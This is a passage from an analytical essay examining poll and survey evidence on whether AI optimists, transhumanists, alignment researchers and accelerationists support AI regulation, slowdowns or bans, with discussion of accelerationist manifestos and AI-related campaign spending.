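| Light | 70, then 70 | 21, then 21 | 8, then 8 |
| Heavy | 60, then 63 | 34, then 29 | 5, then 6 |

Heavy users were a little less likely than others to want more regulation, but about six in ten still did. They were also the least likely to say the government had done too much, while people who never used AI were more than twice as likely as heavy users to say so. Some non-users may distrust government whatever it does, though the poll did not ask about that. The summer figures suggest that the pattern wasn't a fluke of one month, but they are not an independent check on the spring figures, because 1,241 of the same people took part both times.

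Navigator Research found something very similar, with 62 per cent of frequent users wanting more regulation.

However, heavy use of AI is a poor sign of optimism about it. In Annenberg's summer poll, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29 per cent expected a negative one. In spring, 23 per cent had expected a positive impact and 34 per cent a negative one. Many people presumably use AI because it is convenient or their job requires it, and they may not have high hopes for it. Navigator's frequent users were more positive, but still only 40 per cent were more hopeful than anxious, while 26 per cent were more anxious than hopeful.

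Answers to Annenberg's other questions suggest why people who rely on AI would still want rules for it. In spring, 72 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research. In summer, 69 per cent of heavy users expected it to be bad for personal privacy and data security, nearly the same share as among people who never used it. Enthusiastic users can therefore want a privacy law, but their support for one isn't evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

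### Studies outside the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement "that AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. The American average was 5.40.

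They also asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk for society, which is close to a measure of optimism. People who saw a high risk supported regulation more strongly, and so did people who scored higher on three factual questions about AI. Neither trust in technology companies nor left-right ideology made a significant difference.

In the main part of the study, an experiment, each person saw nine pairs of imaginary regulations and picked one from each pair. The regulations differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. These features varied at random so that the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choices. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather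 than innovation, and the other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was considerably weaker among people who saw AI as an opportunity than among those who saw it as a risk.

This experiment can show which kind of regulation optimists prefer, but not whether they want any, because every option was some form of regulation. An accelerationist would presumably have picked the rules that firms write to promote innovation, and so would have looked like a supporter of light regulation. The separate question about whether AI requires regulation is better evidence of whether optimists want it, but that question is very broad. A person who wanted only a law against fraudulent deepfakes could strongly agree.

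A German survey asked directly whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and 90 per cent of respondents said yes. The polling company Forsa interviewed 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone on 26–28 June 2023, and Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding support for AI regulation*. About 37 per cent saw AI developments as an opportunity, 42 per cent as a risk and 21 per cent as both. Even if the 10 per cent who did not say yes all saw AI purely as an opportunity, more than seven in ten of the people in that group would still have wanted legal requirements.

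Cremaschi and colleagues also used a Bayesian network to map which survey answers help to predict others once the remaining answers are taken into account. Believing that AI will make everyday life easier was the best predictor of seeing AI as an opportunity, but it explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in support for legal requirements. Opinions of the EU's planned AI law explained the largest share of that variation, followed by voting intention and exposure to news about AI. Among people who thought the EU's rules were too strict, 73 per cent still wanted some legal requirements.

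A figure of zero does not rule out a weak link, because the method leaves out links that are too weak to improve the model, and there is little variation to explain when nine people in ten give the same answer. AI has also progressed rapidly in the three years since the interviews. But if German techno-optimists had been hostile to regulation in 2023, a survey of this size should have picked it up.

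Comparisons between countries also suggest, though more loosely, that optimism about AI and acceptance of regulators can exist in the same society. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* identifies the countries of Southeast Asia as both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Like Annenberg's totals, this finding cannot prove that the same individuals hold both attitudes. People may also trust their government to regulate AI well without wanting it to do more.

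### Rules, slowdowns and bans

People who want "more regulation" may have different laws in mind. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick their two greatest concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams and cyberattacks to AI threatening humanity. Thirty-five per cent chose damage to the economy, and the same share chose damage to society, such as fake content. A majority for more regulation could therefore include many people worried about scams or homework and few worried about superintelligence.

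On 10–11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours AI safety regulation, asked 1,007 likely American voters about more specific policies, giving them two options at a time. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. They preferred the same standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 per cent to 21, and a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63 per cent to 17.

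Most voters in this poll therefore preferred standards to a ban and a ban to nothing. Both sides of the debate over a ban could quote the poll accurately. Supporters could use the last result alone to say that Americans support banning more powerful AI by more than three to one, and opponents could use the result before it to say that Americans reject a ban by about the same margin.

The institute showed the effect even more clearly with data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. It offered voters an identically worded local ban against two alternatives. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban, compared with 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

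The wording of the options is a reason to discount the exact figures. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility on users. A pollster who favoured the industry might have described the same choice as innovation or bureaucracy. The finding that standards were more popular than a ban is more convincing, because an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI had no obvious reason to make a ban look unpopular.

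The institute's poll also shows that fewer than half of AI enthusiasts rejected regulation outright. Eighteen per cent of voters were more excited about the growth of AI than concerned about its risks, while only 8 per cent of all voters chose no regulation over standards, even if all of them were enthusiasts. The totals don't show how many enthusiasts supported a ban. Twenty-one per cent of voters chose a ban over standards, and that group could have included all of the enthusiasts or none of them.

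Support for slowing AI down is widespread too. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, sums up the usual finding, that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". Twelve days later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found much the same when it offered people four views of what AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. These groups total 77 per cent, so they must include at least 11 percentage points of the 34 per cent who expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives. That means nearly a third of these optimists, at a minimum, wanted a slowdown or a stop.

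Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proved safe. That is more than twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, even though Quinnipiac's condition, that safety can be evaluated, is easier to meet than proof. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict controls on AI, so bias may explain the gap, but the difference in question format may too. Nearly three-quarters of the adults in the Institute's survey supported slow and heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both that and a pause. Quinnipiac asked people to choose the view closest to their own, and many who would accept a pause apparently prefer a slowdown.

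Questions about pace alone are even weaker evidence about policy, because a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. In the February survey reported in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said "too quickly", 2 per cent said "too slowly" and 16 per cent were not sure. Few Americans in either poll shared the accelerationists' complaint that AI is moving too slowly.

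The word "ban" may also put people off a policy that they would otherwise accept. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which amounts to a conditional ban. Yet 66 per cent preferred standards to a ban, so at least 48 per cent of voters gave both answers. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster reads them out one at a time, which probably inflated the 82 per cent. The ban would also have stopped anything more powerful than today's systems, while the statement concerned only AI smarter than humans, so a voter could sensibly oppose the ban and agree with the statement.

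Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of their seven countries preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. This is a difficulty for a global ban, which would have to include both countries because they are the two leading AI powers. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 21 per cent chose an international organisation "such as one run by the United Nations". In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations were among the bodies that people most wanted to decide how advanced AI develops. Americans may well prefer international bodies run by scientists to those run by diplomats.

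### How well optimists stand in for Singularity enthusiasts

All of this evidence concerns ordinary optimists, whose hopes are often modest. When Navigator asked Americans what made them most hopeful about AI, half chose its effects on health and science, such as earlier diagnoses and new treatments, and 36 per cent chose its effects on the economy. A singularitarian might choose the same answers but be hoping for an end to ageing. Someone who only wants shorter waits for test results would lose less if regulators delayed a powerful new system by ten years, and so may give up very little by supporting regulation.

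The polls can also misclassify singularitarians, who think a Singularity would be desirable if people guide it well. Annenberg asked what impact AI will have, not what impact it could have. Someone who hopes for a good Singularity but thinks companies are currently heading for a disastrous one would have to answer "very negative" and would count as a pessimist. The remaining optimists would then be disproportionately people who think the danger is small. If many enthusiasts are worried in this way, the breakdown by optimism understates how many of them want regulation.

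Other differences could have the opposite effect. The early singularitarians came out of a libertarian movement, whereas optimists in general come from across the political spectrum. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for regulation, but they measured ideology from left to right, which could easily hide the views of a small group of committed libertarians among those of everyone else on the right. They also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulation, and Singularity enthusiasts probably know more than most. But enthusiasts who see AI mainly as an opportunity belong to a group that supported regulation less.

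The most serious obstacle is how few Singularity enthusiasts a general poll is likely to include. Suppose, for illustration, that one American adult in a hundred is an enthusiast. Annenberg's spring sample would then contain about 13. Even if all of them were among the 226 or so people who expected AI to have a positive impact, they would make up less than 6 per cent of that group. Whether they all opposed every form of regulation or all supported a global ban, the optimists' overall figure would shift by only a few points. A majority for regulation among AI optimists is therefore compatible with almost any opinion among Singularity enthusiasts, and a pollster who wanted to know what enthusiasts think would have to recruit them specifically.

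## What surveys of transhumanists, technologists and AI researchers show

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of people who believe in the Singularity, but there are polls of groups in which such people are common, including transhumanists, AI researchers and the users of a few websites. Most of these polls are small, nearly all relied on volunteers, and only some included a question about regulating AI. But most of their respondents had probably heard of the Singularity, which may not be true of respondents to a national poll.

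### Transhumanists

A poll of the Extropians' mailing list in February and March 2002 would give critics of the movement the most support. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, 56 per cent of respondents described themselves as libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent had alternative political visions, most of which involved a minimal state. Most respondents also expected something like a Singularity. When asked what year the next breakthrough or shakeup would "radically reshape the future of humanity", they gave an average answer of 2017, and only 21 per cent said there would be no such event.

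The poll recorded political labels, which are only a rough guide to opinions about AI. Many of these people probably did dislike regulation. But most libertarians accept that a government may stop one person from killing another, so a libertarian who thought an AI could kill everyone might accept a law against building it. The list also belonged to the movement's most libertarian wing.

In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians together by about two to one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the association in 1997, and it later became Humanity+. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) describes surveys from 2004 and 2005 that drew more than 1,100 responses, about 45 per cent of them from the United States. The association did not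 quite ask about support for bans, but in 2005, 94 per cent agreed that "being generally open and embracing of new technology" gives people a better chance of turning it to their advantage than trying to ban or prohibit it.

This near-unanimous result is weak evidence of opposition to bans, because the question's wording comes almost directly from the association's own founding declaration. Members were mostly confirming that they agreed with the group they had joined. The same declaration warns that it would be tragic if advanced technology led to the extinction of intelligent life. The question also covered all new technology and offered no option between embracing it and prohibiting it, so a member who wanted unlimited gene therapy and strict licences for AI would have had to say yes.

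A later survey shows that people can agree with this statement and still want an active government. In *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, Hughes (2017) lists the fourteen statements that technoprogressive readers of his institute's website were most likely to accept. These include the views that embracing technology works better than banning it, that the government should provide everyone with basic medical insurance, and that the concentration of wealth is a great social concern. The 94 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that transhumanists disliked bans on whole fields of technology, as Kurzweil and More did, but poor evidence that they disliked regulation.

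The politics of transhumanists also depends on which group is surveyed. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011), which had 120 members at the end of 2010, found that 35 per cent were conservative on economic questions, 33 per cent moderate and 21 per cent progressive. All of its members support the Transhumanist Declaration.

The only poll on world government is about predictions. IEET published the results of a July 2012 poll by Terasem, another transhumanist organisation, which drew 818 responses. About 42 per cent expected a single world government in a hundred years, and 20 per cent expected the abolition of government. People can predict things they don't want, so this is very weak evidence about whether they would want a global regulator.

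### People who say they support singularitarianism

IEET came closer to polling singularitarians in 2013, when it asked its readers how they felt about various movements and more than 400 responded. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. Hardly anyone seems to have supported singularitarianism alone.

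Many of these supporters were on the left. IEET found that 48 per cent of all respondents called themselves technoprogressives, and 63 per cent of those supported singularitarianism. A little under half of the whole sample supported it, so roughly six in ten supporters were technoprogressives. Support was also higher among radical leftists (58 per cent) than among everyone else (45 per cent).

This result is in tension with Hughes's own commentary. He wrote that singularitarianism naturally appeals to libertarians such as the investor Peter Thiel, who in his view dismiss policy questions because they expect the Singularity to solve everything. He also wrote that technoprogressives, unlike singularitarians, tend to insist on collective action and public policy. Hughes may have been right about the movement's donors and leaders, but most supporters of singularitarianism in his survey chose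 the technoprogressive label. IEET was a technoprogressive institute and attracted technoprogressive readers, so the survey shows that people can hold both outlooks, but not how often they do elsewhere.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by singularitarianism. Only 52 per cent of its supporters agreed that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050", compared with 31 per cent of other respondents. Some supporters may have expected a slower change, and others may have disliked the word "cataclysmic". The same ambiguous word appeared in the World Transhumanist Association's third survey, in which almost a third of members predicted such a change by 2040. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, took this to mean that many transhumanists were promoting technologies they expected to have terrible results. That is possible, but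 an optimist who expected the end of ageing and paid work might also have called the change cataclysmic.

Every group in the 2013 survey wanted IEET to give more attention to reducing global catastrophic risks. Hughes responded by asking whether technoprogressives were prepared to support international police action against unsafe AI, of the kind governments have attempted against other weapons of mass destruction. He left the question open. Support for a think tank studying these risks does not imply support for laboratory inspections.

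### AI researchers and technology founders

The company Emerj interviewed 32 AI researchers with doctorates about the Singularity and asked what business and government leaders should do to steer AI towards a better future. *The Role of Business and Government Leaders in Guiding Post-Human Intelligence* reports that 81 per cent said leaders should do something, but 63 per cent said regulation should be avoided and 34 per cent said it was needed. The article is undated, but one respondent described a 2017 Royal Society report as recent, so the interviews probably took place in 2017 or 2018.

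The percentages are compatible because leaders can act without regulating anyone. Of the 32 people in the sample, 26 (81 per cent) wanted leaders to act and 20 (63 per cent) opposed regulation, so at least 14 wanted action but not regulation. The most common suggestion was to prepare for job losses. Others wanted leaders to learn more about AI or use it to improve primary education. At the other extreme, Pieter Mosterman wanted certification, audits and an international board to approve the problems that people give to AI. Peter Voss argued that if governments restricted AI, only outlaws and powerful organisations would work on it, much as Kurzweil had argued about nanotechnology.

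The 63 per cent figure may exaggerate the opposition to regulation, though. Emerj asked an open question and sorted the answers itself. It reports that only one respondent (3 per cent) did not overtly mention regulation, but several of the answers in the article do not mention it at all. Steve Omohundro asked for wider understanding of the issues and better support for people working on them. Hughes talked about unemployment and the distribution of wealth, although he had told the 2007 Singularity Summit that machine minds with dangerous abilities should need licences. The article may have left out parts of their answers, but Emerj may also have assumed that anyone who did not ask for regulation wanted to avoid it.

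Emerj also compared these answers with what each person expected to happen. Among respondents who expected a Singularity and whose scenario fit a category, only one wanted leaders to do nothing. The researchers who called for regulation were most likely to expect humans to merge with machines. Each group contains only a handful of people, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Still, it does not support the idea that people who expect a Singularity want governments to stay out of it. Some of the firmest opponents of action were sceptics, such as Danko Nikolic, who called the problem of AI imaginary.

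Technology founders can also prefer some kinds of government action to others. The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed American technology entrepreneurs and found that they favoured redistribution but opposed regulation. A founder with those views could support generous payments to people who lose their jobs to AI but object to a regulator deciding which AI systems companies may release. However, founders are not necessarily Singularity enthusiasts, and they have a commercial reason to dislike rules on their own companies.

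Surveys of experts' beliefs about AI safety are a poor substitute for questions about policy. Field (2025), for example, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts, their objections and their reactions to safety arguments. An expert may find those arguments convincing and still think regulators would make matters worse, as Yudkowsky did in 2003.

### Alignment researchers, effective altruists and rationalists

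Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, resemble activist singularitarians in that they take very powerful AI seriously and work to make it turn out well. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them and about 250 effective altruists in other fields. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible participant.

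According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, more than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg, who worked on the survey, acknowledged in reply to a reader that the question cannot separate people who want a full pause from those who only want a dramatic slowdown. He said it was meant to find out whether researchers thought the current pace was acceptable. The statement also does not mention governments, so a researcher who wanted companies to slow down voluntarily could have agreed with it.

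AE Studio also measured how much respondents valued liberty, which included resistance to excessive government control. This score was the best single predictor of a researcher's answer about pausing or slowing AI, and presumably those who valued liberty more were less likely to support it. Yet the alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty as a group, and most still supported a pause or slowdown. AE Studio suggested a follow-up study of how the researchers would react to a government-enforced pause.

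Interviews reveal more disagreement about pauses. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises conversations with people working on AI safety, who favoured promoting sensible regulation. When they were asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, common answers included advocating an unhelpful pause and ignoring policy as a possible route to safety. A person can hold both views if they want more work on policy but think that a pause is the wrong policy.

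In August 2025 a LessWrong user tried to settle a dispute about the rationalists. Some critics accused them of wanting to rush AI to live forever, and others accused them of wanting no AGI at all. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* listed a range of policies for readers to agree or disagree with. Only about 30 people voted. An immediate global pause had the strongest support, while an immediate pause by one country alone had almost none. Voters also strongly supported heavy regulation to make progress very slow, and a pause after a major disaster. They only moderately supported a shutdown lasting decades, and strongly opposed never building AGI.

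This combination is what one would expect from cautious singularitarians, who want the technology eventually but would wait for it. Because support for a global pause differs from support for a national one, a poll asking only about "a pause" would also be hard to interpret.

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* reports a companion poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, which drew 39 votes on overall policy. Thirteen per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or AI crossed a threshold. Another 31 per cent preferred some other regulation. About 5 per cent were neutral and 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI. Nine in ten voters therefore wanted some restriction, but the exact proportions deserve little weight because each vote is worth more than two percentage points. The poll's author also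 warned that the voters were a tiny subset of effective altruists and might not be typical.

### How volunteers can distort a poll

Suppose a hypothetical Singularity forum has 10,000 members, half of whom want governments to license advanced AI and half of whom do not. The opponents feel more strongly, so 10 per cent of them answer a poll, compared with 5 per cent of the supporters. With 500 votes against licensing and 250 in favour, the moderators announce that two-thirds of members oppose it. That result is wrong by about 17 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 750 votes is less than four points, but it allows only for chance variation in random sampling. Polling a larger forum would not help if the opponents were still twice as likely to answer.

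The calculation also works in reverse, from a poll's result to the true share. If people who hold a view are twice as likely to respond as people who don't, and a share *s* of respondents hold it, the true share is *s* / (2 − *s*). The table applies this formula to some of the real polls.

| Group and view | Share in the poll (%) | True share if holders of the view were twice as likely to answer (%) |
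|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists who preferred embracing technology to banning it, 2005 | 94 | 89 |
| Effective Altruism Forum voters who wanted some restriction on AI, 2025 | 90 | 82 |
| Alignment researchers who supported a pause or dramatic slowdown, 2024 | At least 60 | At least 43 |
| Extropians who were libertarians or anarchists, 2002 | 56 | 39 |

A factor of two is only an assumption, and the bias could run the other way, in which case the polls understate these views. But the table shows that the transhumanists' preference for embracing technology would remain even with substantial self-selection, while the majorities among alignment researchers and Extropians might disappear.

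The problem is also more likely to affect some polls than others. AE Studio asked about many subjects, including personality and research priorities, and its donations gave people a reason to take part even if they had no strong opinion about a pause. The LessWrong poll was only about whether to speed up or slow down AI, so it was much more likely to attract people who cared about that question.

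Surveys of effective altruists have produced different rankings of AI risk. In AE Studio's survey, respondents rated it a less promising cause than either global health or animal welfare. A critic with access to other survey data objected, in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that in much larger and broader samples global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare well behind both. The critic added that the most engaged effective altruists tend to favour causes that affect the long-term future. A pollster who reaches mainly the most engaged members of a community may therefore get different results from one who reaches the rest, even if every respondent is honest.

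A better survey of Singularity enthusiasts would ask about the beliefs and actions that make someone a singularitarian, and then about specific policies, from audits to a global ban. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that singularitarianism went out of fashion as a movement but still influences how many technical experts think about AGI, and that some of them avoid its language because it sounds mystical. A survey that only asked people whether they are singularitarians would miss them. Surveying a random sample would be expensive. If one adult in a hundred qualified, the pollster would have to screen about 100,000 people to find 1,000 enthusiasts.

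## How organised opponents of AI regulation argue and spend

Enthusiasts who oppose regulating AI are easy to find without a survey, because they publish manifestos and some of them finance election campaigns. Some opponents reject nearly any restraint, while others want a single federal law in place of many state ones.

### Manifestos for acceleration

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Oldenburg and Papyshev write that he treats markets as a kind of intelligence that discovers what people need, and that he often dismisses his critics as Luddites or communists.

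Another Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. The first question is fair, because a law could restrict the most powerful general systems without restricting programs that design drugs. The second is a stronger objection to his argument. Ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, or 36.5 million a year. If advanced AI would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, an assumption generous to Andreessen, a year's delay would kill a little under half of one per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive. If the delay cut the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point, it would on average save more living people than it killed. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that delay would not reduce it, can still agree with Andreessen, but needs a separate argument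 for that belief.

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue for the same policy from physics and natural selection. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous writers Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life does this by replicating, and intelligence helps by finding useful patterns in the environment. They see companies and whole economies as larger organisms doing the same thing. They then borrow a theorem about natural selection, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. They infer that competing experiments in a market will beat central control, and that "over-regulating technologies suppresses variance" and so slows progress.

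These writers are Singularity enthusiasts by almost any definition, since they want to hasten what they call the "technocapital singularity". They have no particular loyalty to biological life. Some older enthusiasts like the movement too. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the Turing Church blogger praised the notes and wanted the world to have a strong dose of libertarianism, while admitting to being more moderate in practice.

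Jezos and bayeslord say they aim to follow the "will of the universe". One of their readers imagined a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. This is a good objection, because nature's tendency towards something is no reason to help it along. The argument from the theorem about selection has a different problem. Variation improves a population because the unfit variants die and the others survive. If one failed experiment could kill everybody, more variety would mean more chances of that failure. So the argument reasonably supports letting many companies try out accounting software, but not letting them race to build superintelligence.

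### Max More and David Wood

After the dispute over relinquishment in 2000, Max More turned his objections into a rule for making decisions. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which he thinks blocks any innovation until someone proves it safe. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he called people's freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He drew largely on discussions at a 2004 Extropy Institute summit, where Kurzweil was a keynote participant. According to an archived encyclopaedia entry, *Proactionary principle*, More wanted people to judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, to consider the opportunities that would be lost under a restriction, and to keep restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

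None of this rules out strict regulation. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of causing extinction, requiring a licence for it would be proportionate, and a ban might be too. More's opposition comes from his low estimate of the danger and his distrust of agencies. In an article for a Terasem journal, he worried that global regulation might impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation, published scorecards and pressure from socially responsible investors.

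More applied the same reasoning to AI in a 2023 essay on "existential opportunity". The futurist David Wood, who calls himself a Singularitarian, replied within the month in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He complained that More had left out responsible development, which lies between stopping AI and rushing it. He also attacked More's arithmetic. More had quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI be uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving. If all eight must hold and each has an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is only 0.4 per cent. Wood answered that disaster could come in several ways, such as a hack, a design flaw or an unforeseen interaction between AIs, so one should add the probabilities rather than multiply them. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total risk of nearly 19 per cent.

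Wood's argument is stronger. His method slightly overstates the total when the routes overlap, but More's is far more fragile. More's conditions are not independent, because an AI that deceives people and improves itself is more likely to be uncontrollable. Raising the probability of each condition to 80 per cent also lifts the product from 0.4 to 17 per cent. In a comment three days later, More said he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up avoiding it. He accepted that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the specific scenario of AI doom.

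Their disagreement about regulation is harder to settle. Wood would allow trial and error when it risks harm, which stays local and which people can learn from, but not when it risks ruin, which is global. More protested that he did want safety measures. He would hold the makers and users of AI accountable through liability law, product recalls and insurance. But he opposed a central Department of AI because he expected industry to capture it, and he cited American nuclear regulation as an example of the damage agencies do.

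Regulatory capture is a reasonable fear in an industry that spends so much on elections. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue. More's remedies therefore suit limited harm much better than catastrophe. His position has changed little since. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a Humanity+ debate in January 2026, he argued against Yudkowsky that excessive caution also does existential harm.

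### If only outlaws have superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. Mindplex, an online magazine for futurists, soon published a reply, *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025). The article noted that AI companies had ignored the Institute's 2023 request for a six-month pause, and argued that investors and armed forces had too much at stake to obey a new one. It warned that a Western ban would give China a monopoly, and that North Korea or criminal gangs might build superintelligence in secret. It concluded that only a good superintelligence could offer real protection against a bad one.

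This is an argument against a Western ban, but the Institute did not limit its call to the West. The writer could still fairly doubt that China would sign or comply. The gangs are a weaker example because the writer imagines them using leaked code, and nobody can leak the code of a superintelligence that hasn't been built. The conclusion has the same weakness as More's case in 2000 for letting open societies develop the technology first, since both depend on somebody knowing how to make a superintelligence good.

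The writer openly states another motive, the belief that creating "our superintelligent mind children" is a cosmic duty. People who believe this must oppose any ban, even one with a perfect inspection system. Yet the essay ends by calling for "international cooperation, and robust governance" as well as faster development, so even this opponent of a ban seems to want some rules. The magazine's contributors do not all agree. *At All Costs* (Fisher, 2024) had earlier described e/acc in its pages as "a new mind virus".

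### Who pays for the campaigns

Andreessen has also spent heavily on politics. He is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began work in August 2025. Super PACs are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on a site that tracks political money, reports that the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on elections across 50 races. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Together, these four people supplied about 93 per cent of the money raised.

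The network itself reports a higher total of over $140 million by April, including affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. The table compares the two networks, using figures from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

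| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws in force unless a comprehensive federal law replaces them |
| Spending by the end of June 2026 | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Record in primaries by early July | 25 wins and 1 loss among candidates it backed | 10 wins and 1 loss |
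| Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Public First also takes industry money. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that none of the money be spent on elections, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its motives may be mixed too.

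Total "AI industry" spending is a poor measure of opposition to regulation. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* counts more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal candidates and groups in the 2026 election cycle. That figure includes $15.4 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, which belongs to Public First, and $42 million for Donald Trump, whom a donor might support for reasons unrelated to AI.

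### One federal rule or none

Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, not an absence of rules. The industry argues that fifty different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage (The Next Web, 2026). A company could sincerely want a national framework so that it has only one set of rules to follow. It could also want Congress to override state laws, which is known as preemption, and put little in their place. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing".

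The Leading the Future network does not oppose all regulation. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the final disclosure law but still campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress, largely because he had wanted the stricter version.

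A federal law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaces. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence might well accept the freeze in return for good audits of the leading laboratories, though someone who worries about consumer protection would lose more from that trade.

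One way to tell the two kinds of support apart is to ask whether a group would still want a national law tougher than the state laws. Leading the Future's conduct over the RAISE Act suggests it would not, though this is only one case. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, has said he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach.

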